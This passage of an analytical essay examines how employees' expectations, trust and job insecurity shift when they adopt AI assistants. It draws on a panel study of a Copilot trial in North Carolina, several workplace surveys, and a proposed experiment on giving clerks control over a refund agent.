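*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) is a panel study, which removes part of the problem by following the same people over time. It surveyed employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software such as Word and Outlook. Participants received training before and during the trial, and a person had to review all of Copilot's output before it was used. The analysis covers 124 of the 175 participants.

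After eight weeks, participants considered the assistant less useful than they had expected. Their trust in it, their intention to use it and how easy they found it to use did not change significantly. With 124 people, the study could have missed a change in trust smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it should have detected a change close to the jump that Workday's figures imply. However, Workday asked about trust in the organisation, whereas Shoghli and colleagues asked about trust in the assistant.

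Individual views changed more than the averages showed. The researchers sorted participants by their initial answers into "Skeptics", "Cautiously Positive" users and "Champions". By the end, 40% of the Skeptics had become Cautiously Positive, and 68% of the Champions had moved to a less enthusiastic group. Experience may have corrected extreme expectations in both directions.

However, some of this movement would have happened even if employees had never used Copilot. Suppose an employee's usual enthusiasm is 4 out of 5, but she fills in the first survey after an inspiring talk and scores 4.5, which makes her a Champion. Eight weeks later she is back to her usual 4, and the study counts her as having cooled. Similarly, people who first answered on a bad day can seem to have become more enthusiastic. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The sizes of the three groups changed only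 modestly, which is consistent with much of the movement being of this kind. A control group that took both surveys without receiving Copilot would have shown how much of it was.

The trial used an assistant, not an agent, so it does not show what would happen after eight weeks with software that settles claims by itself. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, but they surveyed people only once, and enthusiasts tend to gain experience sooner, so experience may not be the cause. Experience may also make people value their own judgement more. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of AI users said they treated AI output as a starting point and stayed "responsible for the thinking", and the most advanced users put even more emphasis on human judgement.

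### Job insecurity and knowledge

Frontline employees have more reason than their managers to fear that an agent will replace them, and in EY's survey they worried about it more. But of all respondents, 84% were eager to embrace agents in their role and 56% worried about their job security, so at least 40% (84 + 56 − 100) felt both.

Job insecurity can also lead chief executives and frontline employees to opposite views on how much autonomy AI agents should have. The World Economic Forum reports that half of chief executives believe their own job depends on integrating AI successfully in 2026, which gives them a strong motive to deploy agents quickly. A clerk may worry that the same deployment will eliminate her job, so she could argue for less autonomy while an equally worried chief executive argues for more.

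In the North Carolina trial, concern about jobs and skills rose while trust in the assistant stayed about the same. This suggests that job insecurity is at least partly separate from distrust of the assistant. An employer who proves that an agent is accurate may reassure staff about errors but also make them more worried about losing their jobs.

Differences in how well people understand agents would explain some of the differences between ranks fairly well. In BCG's survey, managers understood agents only about as well as frontline employees did, and the two groups gave nearly identical answers on guidance and mental strain. Leaders understood agents better and answered differently on both. But managers and frontline employees may also have similarly little say over which agents their company deploys, so differences in control would explain the pattern equally well. And although leaders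 understood agents better, they were no less concerned about accountability.

After training on the assistant and using it, the North Carolina participants were less concerned about accuracy and privacy, but their trust had not measurably risen. Learning about an assistant may therefore reduce particular worries without making people willing to give it more authority. Everyone in the trial received training and access together, so it cannot separate their effects.

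An employer can't randomly assign clerks to be executives, but it could vary two things that distinguish the roles, which are control over the agent and responsibility for its mistakes. For example, it could give 200 purchasing clerks the same refund agent and the same training. Half of the clerks would set the largest amount the agent may concede, and a manager would set it for the other half. Within each half, the company would tell 50 randomly chosen clerks that they will answer for bad settlements, and tell the rest that the manager will. After two months, all the clerks would rate how comfortable they are with the agent settling claims alone. If clerks who set the limit are more comfortable only when the manager answers for losses, then giving staff a say will do little to make them comfortable if they also have to take the blame.
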